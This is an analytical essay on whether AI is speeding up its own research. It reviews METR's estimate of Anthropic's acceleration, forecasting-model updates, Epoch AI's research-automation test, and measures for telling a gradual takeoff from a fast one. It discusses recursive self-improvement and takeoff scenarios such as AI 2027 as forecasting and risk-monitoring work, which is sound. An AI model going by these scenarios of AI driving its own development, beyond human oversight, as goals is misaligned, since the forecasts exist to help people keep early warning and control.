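METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

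The published evidence is weaker than the evidence METR saw. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders still have good reason to believe that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but they have less reason to rely on the figure of 80%, because they can't check how METR chose between those interpretations.

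Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that Google DeepMind's internal index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment. The two companies might be at different stages, but Google's explanation also shows that one result above the trend does not establish that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

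DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, soon gave a different account. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing abilities. But AI can be a major factor without speeding up progress, for instance if each improvement has become harder to find. The October report is better evidence on the rate of progress because it compares measurements over time.

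*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of AI agents on whole research projects. The agents had to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The test is demanding but covers only one technique.

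AI could fail this test and still double the speed of research. Suppose engineering takes 60% of a project's time and choosing what to try takes 40%. If AI does the engineering six times as fast, the project takes half as long, although people still supply all the ideas. Even with instant engineering, the project would take 40% as long, so research could be at most 2.5 times as fast until AI could also choose what to try.

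So far, AI seems weakest at such choices. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers. Time horizons could therefore keep doubling while the main obstacle to automating research remains.

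### A forecasting model caught by surprise

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, built a model in which AI helps to develop better AI. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. The model's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Like Roodman's model in 1820, it had allowed for acceleration but predicted less of it.

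The group then used several methods to forecast when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in choosing good experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
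| Keep only runs of the feedback model that match today's 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These forecasts fall within about a year and a half of one another, much closer than the four extensions of the time-horizon trend, but they aren't independent because most of them rely on information from Anthropic. The last method keeps the few simulated histories in which AI improved itself unusually quickly, which assumes that the model has the right structure and only its settings were wrong. If the model left out a temporary cause, such as the shift towards reinforcement learning, these histories would accelerate too quickly. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the filtered forecast became later.

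An earlier comparison gave the opposite result. In 2025 the group had published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress, measured mostly from public results, was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that estimate to about 75% in July. By November, the estimated speed-up due to AI, which drives progress in the scenario, was five months ahead of it.

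### Which measures would change first?

A leading indicator changes before the thing we want to forecast. No AI takeoff has happened, so we can't yet confirm that any measure is a leading indicator of one. We can only ask which measures are closest to the supposed cause. World output is far from it. Time horizons and the ECI should respond much sooner, but like total output, they combine AI's contribution with others, such as those of human researchers and computing power. AI's contribution could therefore grow quickly without changing the trend, like the small, fast-growing sector in Hanson's model.

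It is therefore better to measure AI's contribution separately. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would mean coding was fully automated. They subtracted 1 from the speed-up and estimated how quickly the remainder doubled. If engineers work 1.2 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.2. After three doublings it is 1.6, and engineers work 2.6 times as fast. However, these figures often come from engineers' own reports, which may be too optimistic.

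Epoch AI has proposed another measure, based on a list of more than sixty AI research tasks. It rated each from 0 to 5 according to how far current AI can automate it. Tracking these ratings could show whether AI is taking over the remaining human tasks one by one or a few hard ones are delaying the rest. But the ratings are judgements, and a forecaster who left an important task off the list could be badly misled.

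The most useful measures may also be private. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at the company's public models could still argue this. Outsiders in 2026 were thus somewhat like a forecaster in 1750 who had no figures for the sector that mattered, although in 2026 the figures existed and were kept private.

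Even people who have the figures can recognize a change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A delay of almost four months is negligible beside the centuries in Kremer's data, but it is about as long as one doubling of the time horizon.

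Revenue comes later, because customers have to find AI useful before they pay for it. It also combines companies growing at different rates. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company had grown faster than before. Todd thought the important question was whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast once it supplied most of the revenue.

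### What fast and gradual takeoffs would look like

The next table applies Christiano's account of a gradual takeoff and Yudkowsky's account of a fast one to these measures.

| Measure | Gradual takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on research speed | Rises step by step, for instance from 1.2-fold to 2-fold to 4-fold | Small until AI can do whole projects, then very large |
| Time horizons | Doubling times shorten repeatedly | Steady trend, then a jump |
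| AI companies' revenue | Grows faster before research is fully automated | May have no time to respond |
| World output | Doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | Near its usual growth until very late |

The evidence from Anthropic fits the gradual account better. If METR is right, AI has sped up research substantially before it can reliably complete an original research project alone. Someone who strongly believed in a sudden threshold should have thought this less likely. The fall in time-horizon doubling times also fits the gradual account, though a temporary effect of reinforcement learning could also explain it. Normal growth in world output fits both accounts.

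AI progress could start gradually and still accelerate sharply later. Davidson divides the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings persuaded him that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. Progress doubled without extra growth in computing power, which counts against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel any gain in labour, though such a shortage could still slow progress later. Davidson substantially revised his forecast of when AI will automate research, but only moderately revised his estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating.

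Epoch AI's test could help distinguish the two accounts if it is repeated on new methods. If the agents' share of the human improvement rises from 15% to 30% and then 60%, with research speeding up along the way, people may get useful warning before AI can work alone. If scores stay low for several generations of models and then pass 100% in a single generation, the measures that had looked steady will have given very little warning. Frequent testing matters in either case because, at the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, a six-month gap between tests would cover a year of progress at the old rate.
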